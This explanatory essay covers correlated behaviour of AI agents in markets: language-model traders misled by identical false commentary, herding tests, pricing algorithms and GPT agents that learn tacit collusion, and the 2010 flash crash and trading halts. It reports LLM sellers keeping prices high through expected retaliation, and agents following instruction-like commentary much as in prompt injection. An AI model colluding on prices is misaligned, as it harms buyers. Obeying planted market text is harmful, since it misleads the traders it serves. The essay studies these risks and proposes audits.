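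## Common cause: language-model traders in a simulated market

In the simulated job market, one firm's decision about an applicant didn't change what the next firm saw. But in a financial market, every order moves the price that all traders see next, so a shared mistake can build on itself. Ross and colleagues simulated a small market to find out when language-model traders keep the price close to the asset's true value and when they drive it away.

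### Correcting the price, and everything else

Suppose a share is worth $120 but sells for $100. Ross and colleagues divide each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part is the trader's response to the $20 gap between value and price. The remainder is everything else that affects the order, such as a recent rise in the price, a shortage of cash or a news story. Trader *i*'s order is then

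*a*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*G* + *r*ᵢ,

where *G* is the gap, *λ*ᵢ is the number of shares the trader typically buys per dollar of gap, and *r*ᵢ is the remainder. The researchers find *λ*ᵢ by fitting a straight line to the trader's orders, so the remainder has no linear relationship with the gap. It need not be a mistake, since a trader who has run out of cash has a good reason not to buy.

The corrective parts of different traders' trades are similar because everyone is responding to the same gap, and together they move the price towards the true value. The remainders don't correct the price in this way. They cancel if one trader buys five shares too many and another buys five too few, but they add up if a thousand traders all buy five too few because they read the same story. Ross and colleagues call the shared part of these errors, which corresponds to the fixed term in the variance formula, a risk floor.

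Agreement on the correction is harmless only if the traders don't overreact. In the simulated market, the price moves by *δ* times the average order. If every trader orders *λ* times the gap *G* between the true value and the price, the gap after one round is (1 − *δλ*)*G*. The gap halves each round when *δλ* is 0.5. If *δλ* is above 1, the price overshoots the true value, and if it is above 2, each swing is larger than the last.

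### Seven models and 64 scenarios

In the first experiment, which involved no market, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 descriptions of a trading situation, which varied in the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers to each description, removed the corrective part and calculated how closely the remainders moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

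The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Having the same provider did not significantly predict the correlation. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

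They also measured how much averaging helps. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below about 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' remainders. On these figures, averaging eight models would give a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each model appears in six of them, so they are not independent observations, and a standard significance test overstates how certain the result is. The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper's table of capability scores lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of those include only three pairs with a shared provider. That is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a provider, and Kim and colleagues,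 who compared far more models, did find a small one in their question sets.

Correlation may also rise with capability simply because more capable models answer more consistently. Less random noise raises the correlation between two models even if the part they share stays the same. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises with capability only if the correlation grows by more than the variance shrinks. They report one floor for the whole panel, not separate ones for strong and weak models, so they have shown that correlation rises with capability but not that the floor does.

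### When the shared information is right

For the second experiment, Ross and colleagues built a market for one asset and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Each model trader was given the current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The other participants were a market maker, which quoted prices, and noise traders, which bought and sold at random.

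The researchers replaced more and more of the noise traders with agents that all ran on the same model, and measured the tracking error, the average distance between price and true value. With all three models, the error fell steadily as the share of model traders rose. The table shows the results when every trader ran on a model.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap (*λ*) | Tracking error |
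|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

At a gap of $20, these values of *λ* imply orders of about 30, 25 and 23 shares. The model that placed the largest orders kept the price closest to the true value, although it had the lowest general capability scores of the three. With only three models, such a neat ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

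So agents that behave alike can make a market work better. The task was easy, however, because each agent received an estimate of the true value and only had to compare it with the price. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices also stayed near the true value in a different experimental market. The model traders in that market ended up with more similar portfolios than human traders did, which suggests that their strategies varied less.

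### When the shared information is wrong

In the third experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral condition, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and the model traders still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did. In the other condition, all eight pieces claimed the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one.

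With the false commentary, adding model traders increased the market's tracking error. When every trader was a model, the error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. In these all-model markets, every order moved the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under false commentary only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

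The reversal is clearest just after the true value jumps from $100 to $120, while the price is still $100. An agent with a *λ* of 1.25 that trusts the $120 estimate buys 25 shares. If it believes, after reading the commentary, that $120 is 25% too high, it values the share at $96 and sells five, a change of −30 from its usual order. One such agent among a thousand independent traders would hardly affect the price. But here every agent has read the same commentary, so the average remainder is also −30, which outweighs the correction of +25.

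This may also explain why about half of the orders from Haiku and Sonnet were correct, although the agents were probably not guessing. If they all accepted a value of $96, they would sell until the price reached $96 and then buy and sell around that level. Because the true value was $120, each purchase would count as correct even though the agents were keeping the price $24 too low.

In an appendix, Ross and colleagues split the remainder into a part shared by agents on the same family of models, a part shared by all agents, and a part specific to each agent. Mixing model families averages out only the first part. If the three parts make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance, then 70% of the variance survives averaging in a large population on a single family. With four equally common families, this falls to 40%, and no number of families can bring it below 30%. False commentary that everyone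 reads adds to the part shared by all agents, so a population with many different models would still be exposed to it. This prediction comes from the algebra and was not tested in the simulations, because each simulated market contained only one model.

### How much the simulations show

Ross and colleagues ran each condition of the second experiment five times and each condition of the third three times, with three models in each. The appendices give the derivation, the market rules and the capability scores but no robustness checks, such as runs with other market depths, other schedules for the true value or differently worded commentary. They varied the share of model traders but not the total number of traders, so they did not directly test whether the floor persists as the population grows.

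Some of the shared behaviour also comes from the simulation's design. All agents began with the same cash and shares, so they tended to reach their limits at the same time. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of the behaviour common to all agents. Real traders start with different holdings, and a real market would also contain people who ignored the commentary and bought the underpriced share, pushing its price back up. However, Ross and colleagues note that strategic behaviour and falling liquidity in a real market could amplify or dampen the effect.

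The main weakness of the third experiment is that the commentary told the agents what to do. The agents had no independent way to check the estimate, and all eight pieces agreed in every round. An agent that sold may have been persuaded, or may only have been following an instruction, as in prompt injection. Wrong commentary that gave no instruction would have tested ordinary misinformation better, as would a mix of five bearish and three bullish pieces.

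Other work suggests weaker cues can matter too. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* found that cues which slightly shifted people's choices had larger effects on models, sometimes improving their choices and sometimes worsening them. *Fin-Bias* (2026) asked models for investment ratings based on analysts' reports. When the report included the analyst's rating, many models agreed with it more than 90% of the time on average. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude mostly agreed 85–90% of the time even without seeing it. Much of the agreement therefore came from the rest of the report. Either way, many investors whose agents read the same analyst could end up with the same rating.

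### Do language models follow the crowd?

Agents can also move together by copying each other, but the evidence on this is more reassuring. In economics, herding means ignoring one's own information to do what others have done. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for herding by repeating an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2009). The original participants were 32 finance professionals in London, and Hansen and Lee used four language models instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

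Traders buy and sell an asset that starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. In the first version of the game, the market maker adjusts the price fully after each trade, and following one's own signal is always profitable on average. In the second, the market maker doubts that anyone has real information and adjusts the price only a little. After several purchases, the asset can be so underpriced that buying is profitable on average even with a bad signal.

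The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, whereas Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in about 5–6% of decisions.

The models' explanations suggest that they were overlooking useful evidence, although their behaviour looks like independent judgement. Hansen and Lee (2026), in slides for a June conference, give an example from the second version in which earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal meant a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100, so it should sell at 62. This left out the evidence from the other traders' decisions. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount, so three more purchases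 than sales turn even odds into about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal multiplies the odds by 3/7, which still leaves nearly 5 to 1. The asset was therefore worth about 83 on average, and the trader should have bought.

Hansen and Lee also tested whether instructions could make the models herd. Telling a model to act as a professional trader who maximises the firm's profits changed little. Telling the models explicitly when it was profitable to follow the crowd had a much larger effect. The table compares the results for the second instruction.

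| | Professionals | Models without guidance | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd | About 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Average expected profit, in the game's currency | Not reported | 3.8 | 15.0 |

The guidance roughly quadrupled expected profit, so a trading firm would have a strong reason to build something like it into its agents. But a real firm seldom knows when the crowd is right, and Hansen and Lee doubt that anyone could give such precise guidance outside the laboratory.

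The guided agents also created a risk of rare but severe errors. Hansen and Lee used the recorded choices to simulate 1,000 markets over 100 rounds. In a typical market, guided agents moved the price toward the true value faster than unguided agents or professionals did. But the average error never disappeared, because in a few markets the first traders received wrong signals and everyone else followed them. After 100 rounds, three-quarters of the markets had an error of 0.13 or less, but the worst had an error of 99.99.

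In another variation, one model made mistakes that had nothing to do with copying others. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, while Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. If a thousand traders had relied on Claude 3.5, the change of colours would have made them all trade in the wrong direction at once.

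Models do follow the crowd in some other settings. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measured how far agents' recommendations shifted when they could see what others had recommended. It compared these shifts with those of people in Music Lab, an online experiment that showed participants how often others had downloaded each song. The models' average shift was about nine times that of people under weak social influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed, but crowd-following clearly depends on the model and the task.

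*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found pronounced human-like tendencies among AI agents in a simulated market. The agents' trades followed their stated expectations more closely than people's do, and changing the prompt could change the agents' behaviour.

### Private signals and shared ones

The two sets of experiments do not contradict each other. Hansen and Lee measured whether agents copy one another and explicitly left aside the correlation that comes from a shared model. Ross and colleagues measured the effect of giving every agent the same information.

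Agents that always follow their own signals protect the market only if those signals differ. Suppose 100 traders each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and all of them follow it. The chance that most of them trade in the wrong direction is about one in 100,000. If all 100 receive the same signal, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong. Both groups would get a perfect score for independence in Hansen and Lee's experiment.

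Liu raises this problem in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asking what would count as private information for an AI trader when almost everything it can read is public. Liu also points out that the human results date from before 2009, and that the models may avoid herding because finance professionals helped to train them. Hansen and Lee themselves accept that investors' signals could become more alike if many of them used AI to interpret the news.

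### What checks on each trader would have found

Before the false commentary appeared in the third experiment, an identity check would have confirmed the name and principal of every agent in the market. If the credentials also named the model, comparing them could have shown that all the agents ran on the same one, such as Haiku. But no credential would have listed the commentary the agents were about to read.

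Under neutral commentary, all of an agent's orders moved the price in the right direction. After 50 such orders, the agent would have had an excellent reputation, with a beta score of 51/52, or 0.98. Under false commentary, the share of correct orders fell to between 42% and 68%. The scores would have started to fall only once the price was already wrong, and they would have fallen for every agent, so there would have been no better agent to switch to.

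A deposit would not have helped, even with a correlation penalty like Ethereum's, because no agent committed a fault that anyone could prove. Selling a share at the market price is legitimate, even if the seller is mistaken about its value. A cryptographic proof would have shown only that the model produced each order from the text it received. Limits on order size could have slowed the fall in price, but they would also have slowed the correction when the agents were right.

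The most useful check would have been on who wrote the commentary. Eight pieces that agree look like eight independent sources, but one party can write them all under different names, as in a Sybil attack. An agent that traced the authors could have discovered this and given the eight pieces the weight of one. This is still a check on a single counterparty, but it covers an input that all the agents share. It would fail if the source was honest but wrong.

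Finding the correlation requires comparing the agents with one another. Ross and colleagues recommend auditing whole populations of models alongside the usual tests of each one. Their first experiment could serve as a template because it only requires giving every model the same scenarios, with no need for trading records or a past crash. An auditor could add false commentary to some of the scenarios and count how many models switch from buying to selling.

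## Mutual adaptation: pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

The traders in the simulated market went wrong together because they had all read the same commentary. Sellers' agents can keep prices high without any shared text, because each one adjusts to the prices the others set. This can happen even when every sale is honest, every seller is identified and the sellers exchange no messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sellers keep prices up without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

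### Why undercutting may not be worthwhile

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, for which they pay $100 a pair, and each day 100 customers either buy from one of the shops or buy nothing. The figures below follow the demand formula used in the two main experiments on this subject, with all prices multiplied by 100.

| Prices | Pairs sold per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $147 | 47 each | $2,200 each |
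| Both charge $192 | 37 each | $3,400 each |
| One charges $166, the other $192 | 62 and 22 | $4,100 and $2,000 |

A single owner of both shops would charge $192. If both shops charge that price and each considers only today's profit, either one would earn the most by cutting its price to $166. The other would then earn the most at about $155, and the cuts would continue until both charged $147. This is the competitive price, because neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone.

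Now suppose each shop expects the other to answer any cut by charging $147 the next day. A shop that undercuts earns $4,100 on the first day and $2,200 on the second, or $6,300 in total. If it keeps its price at $192, it earns $6,800 over the same two days. Both shops therefore stay at $192, although neither has promised the other anything. Their customers pay $45 more per pair than they would at $147, and about 20 fewer people in every 100 buy headphones.

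This works only if the shops can see each other's prices, remember them and give weight to future profit. Pricing software can easily meet all three conditions.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects each price to bring, now and later, in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program updated one of them:

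new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round).

In the main experiment, the weight on new results (*α*) was 0.15 and the weight on future profit (*δ*) was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and relied more on their tables as time passed. About 67% of choices were still random after 100,000 rounds, and 2% after a million.

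Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs. Nearly all the pairs ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit on a scale from 0%, the competitive profit, to 100%, the profit of a single owner. The pairs averaged 85%, or about $3,200 a day for each shop in the headphone example. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average ranged from 70% to 90%.

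High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs with no memory also raised prices, even though they could not punish a price cut. To rule out bad learning, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, then let both return to their learned strategies.

The rival program retaliated by cutting its own price in the next round, for example from a shared price of $178 to about $154. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price first ended up worse off as a result. When the forced cut was small, both programs then lowered their prices further, which would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their old level.

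The programs also priced almost competitively when retaliation could not work. With *δ* at 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. These tests are strong evidence that expected retaliation kept prices up, at least in this simulated market.

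### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither agent was told the demand formula or that its rival was a program.

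The researchers told every agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, but used two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that profit was important and warned against actions that would undermine it. In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. They did not mention collusion or retaliation in either version.

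With the reminder about undercutting, the average price in the last 50 rounds was $169 on the headphone scale, well above the competitive $147. With the emphasis on profit, prices were higher, sometimes above $192, and profits were close to those of a single owner. When the researchers asked agents with the other instructions whether a lower price would sell more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder did not work by teaching the agents anything new.

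The agents' notes suggest one reason for the high prices, as some warned against starting a price war. To test the effect of such warnings, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a warning and let the agent set its price again. This raised prices by about $4, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These effects were small compared with the gap of $22 or more between the agents' prices and the competitive level.

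The agents also responded slightly to each other's price changes. When the rival's last price was $10 lower, an agent with the profit instructions set its next price about $1 lower, and an agent with the undercutting reminder set it about 20 cents lower. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than Calvano and colleagues have, because it is a correlation in ordinary play, whereas they forced a price cut and observed the response.

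Instructions can also have the opposite of the effect a user would expect. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder. But when Fish and colleagues added a statement to the undercutting version that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, average prices hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

In a repeated auction, a different phrase almost removed the problem. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, say $100. Agents reminded that lower bids cost less made an average profit of $11.50, while those reminded that higher bids win more often bid nearly the full $100 and made 60 cents. Collusion by language models is therefore not inevitable, but a merchant would have trouble predicting which wording leads to it.

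### Newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit instructions. The average price was $179 and the median $172. Profits were a little under halfway between the competitive level and that of a single owner. The tendency has survived two years of progress, as the researchers emphasise, but it may also have weakened, because GPT-4 had come close to the maximum profit with the same instructions. The newer agents also had a different memory system, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

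Fish and colleagues report that their 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models colluded using other ways to communicate.

Sellers can avoid competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms with memory divided the market, each specialising in some of the goods, without sending each other messages. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of buyers' own shopping agents.

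### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the cost of oil.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. They looked at how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and to changes in the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About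 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts fell in the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market.

Stations that adopted pricing algorithms might have been better managed or in areas where margins were rising anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted them as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

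Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations with no local competitor. Those stations would have benefited too if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it.

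In a preliminary draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 3.4 cents a litre, or nearly 30%, when both adopted the software, and did not change when only one did. The draft used a slightly different test for adoption, and the researchers later revised their estimates, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. They also found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. That delay is more consistent with software that gradually learns not to compete than with software that is good at predicting demand.

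After every station in a market had adopted the software, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast matching makes undercutting pointless, as in the headphone example. The researchers did not observe the software operating and do not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

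### Three objections

One objection is that Q-learning is far too slow. At one typical setting the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per round. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Evidence from language models answers the objection more convincingly, because they were charging high prices within 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks for a shop that changes its price every hour.

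Another objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. Calvano and colleagues made theirs harder in several ways, one at a time.

| Change to the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

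Each change weakened collusion, but none ended it. But a real market would combine several of these changes, and neither experiment tested pricing with more than four sellers. The results are a better guide to two petrol stations in a small town than to a site with hundreds of people selling second-hand phones.

Finally, collusion might break down when sellers use different programs. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had already learned to collude and gave each a new partner. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. But they used the same kind of program for the new partners and leave mixed types as an open question.

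Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit instructions with one given the undercutting reminder. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder charged less and earned more. A merchant who noticed this might change its agent's instructions, which would lower prices somewhat. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the experiment does not show how different models would price against each other.

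### What a buyer's checks would find

Suppose a buyer's agent is shopping for the headphones and checks both shops thoroughly. Both shops have genuine credentials, and their past customers received what they ordered, so both have excellent ratings. Lowering their ratings for high prices would not help the buyer choose between them, since both charge $192.

An Ethereum staker that signs two conflicting votes can lose its deposit because the signatures prove the fault. Neither shop has committed a fault that anyone could prove, so a deposit gives no protection here. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular model set the price, but not what that model would have charged against a more competitive rival.

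The purchase also fits within a $200 spending limit. If the user lowered the limit to $150, the agent would avoid the high price but buy no headphones. One buyer's refusal would hardly affect the shops' profits. If most buyers set the same limit, the shops would lose sales and have a reason to charge less, but that requires many buyers to act together.

Publishing prices can even make the problem worse. Buyers' agents need machine-readable prices to compare shops, but sellers' agents can use the same prices to spot an undercutting rival within seconds. Clark and Ershov make this point about the German rule that petrol stations must disclose their prices.

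### What competition law covers

Competition law has traditionally focused on communication between competitors, because high prices alone are poor evidence of wrongdoing. Clark and Ershov wrote in June 2023 that whether sellers charging the same price had broken the law depended on how they arrived at that price.

| How prices came to be high | Legal position in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Sellers agree to fix prices and use software to do it | Existing law applies |
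| Competitors use one vendor's software, which coordinates their prices | Possible "hub-and-spoke" collusion, with the vendor as the hub |
| Each seller adopts software on its own, and the programs learn to keep prices high | No violation in most jurisdictions |

Sharing a vendor matters most when the vendor also collects its customers' data. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. A similar case accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating through a shared program. These were allegations, and both situations differ from that of the two headphone shops, whose programs had access to each other's prices but shared nothing else.

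Two shops that use the same language model fall somewhere in between. They have a common supplier, but it need not pass information between them. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each agent queried the model separately, and the provider did not train on the queries. The researchers quote a law firm that warns clients not to adopt pricing software with the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. A merchant who picks a popular model without that understanding would be harder to accuse of collusion.

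Prosecutors still expect companies to know what their software does. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said in a speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Many merchants would struggle to meet that standard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

The knowledge is also split between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines other areas of law, including financial services and data protection. It finds that developers know their models' weaknesses and customers know how they will use the models, but neither has the other's knowledge. With pricing agents, neither may know how a competitor's agent will respond.

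Some economists want authorities to look for pricing rules that sustain collusion rather than for communication. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested further options if evidence of harm emerged. In cases of prohibited conduct, a company might have to show that its algorithm had not contributed. The law might also be extended to the specialists who supply the software.

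### What an authority can detect

Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol stations' pricing software, which would show whether neighbouring stations use the same product. An authority could also compare margins before and after adoption, as the German study did, but this requires detailed price records and can detect the harm only after customers have paid the higher prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain the pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market. An investigator could force a price cut and watch the response, which is impossible with human managers. The result would need careful interpretation, since a program that matches the cut may be competing rather than punishing. In their draft, Assad and colleagues also mention a theoretical model by Brown and MacKay in which pricing software raises prices without collusion, so a ban on retaliation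 might not bring prices down to $147.

Language models make such tests harder. Their behaviour depends on the exact instructions and on their notes from earlier rounds, so an investigator would need both. Searching the notes for incriminating plans would not be enough, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues examined mentioned a price war.

The investigator would also have to obtain every seller's program, with whatever it had learned, and run them against each other. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs that had not trained together, most of the extra profit disappeared at first, so a program that had been colluding could look nearly competitive in a short test against an unfamiliar one.

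## Controls on the whole population: the 2010 flash crash and trading halts

A stock exchange can respond to a collapse in prices within seconds by stopping all trading, because it does not first have to decide who is at fault. An investigator, by contrast, may need months to show that several pricing programs keep prices high together. Many of the current American rules on trading halts date from the years after 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about 36 minutes.

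### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. It begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Markets had been nervous all day because of economic news from Europe, according to Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010).

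The company used a program that was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next minute was 1,800. If volume doubled, the target doubled too, even if volume had risen only because other traders were reselling the contracts the program had just sold.

Many of the first buyers of the E-Mini futures were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts with one another but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold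 the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard responds to chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then set a new starting price, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

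Many individual shares kept falling because their buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. Initial figures from SEC (2010) show how far the main prices were below the previous day's close:

| Time | S&P 500 index | E-mini futures |
|---|---|---|
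| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.78% |
| 2:40 | −4.35% | −4.43% |
| 2:45–2:47 | −8.58% | −9.18% |
| 3:00 | −4.90% | −5.12% |
| 4:00 | −3.30% | −3.48% |

### What the existing checks missed

The futures market already had strong checks on each participant. Brokers had to register, and the exchange recorded which accounts made each trade. Traders had to post margin, a deposit against losses, and the exchange limited the size of each trader's position. The mutual fund company was a known customer with a legitimate reason to sell.

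None of these checks compared the sale with what the other traders could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the accounts that regularly bought and sold within the day without building up large positions. Over four days, including 6 May, these accounts together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. Only someone with the records of all the accounts could have known this, because traders could see the orders closest to the current price but not who had placed them or how much anyone already held.

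Testing the high-frequency programs in advance might not have helped either, because they did not have to malfunction to take part in a collapse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between price changes and these traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the three previous days.

### The dispute over the cause

The official report treats the large sale as the trigger, but Chilton, then a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Daly's *The Telltale Trade* called the sale inopportune and denied that there was a systemic problem. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants, but did not cause it.

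The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale and only waited for buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the program's orders were for sale at the market price. The same study suggests that the normal link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index broke down. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016.

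These explanations can each be partly true. They differ more on what started the fall than on why it went so far. It went so far because sellers wanted to sell far more than the remaining buyers would take. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a theory by Huang and Wang in which such an imbalance can arise without bad news. Standing ready to buy all day is expensive, so traders who do it keep too little capacity for a sudden rush of selling.

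### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges had been able to halt the whole stock market since the crash of 1987, but in 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow's low on 6 May was 9.16% below the previous close. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

Within weeks, regulators introduced a trial of short pauses for individual stocks. Price bands replaced these from 2013, and the market-wide thresholds became lower in the same year. The main rules are now:

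| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies' shares above $3 | 5% from the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a pause of at least five minutes if the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
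| Market-wide halt, level 2 | Down 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Down 20% | Market closes for the day |

The bands are wider for low-priced shares, and for large companies' shares near the end of the trading day. Under today's rules, the 8.58% fall in 2010 would have triggered a level 1 halt.

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but this is risky when some of those shares are not trading. Pauses meant to protect single securities therefore made others harder to price. The S&P 500 did not fall by 7%, which would have triggered a market-wide halt and paused the funds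 and shares together. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a pause.

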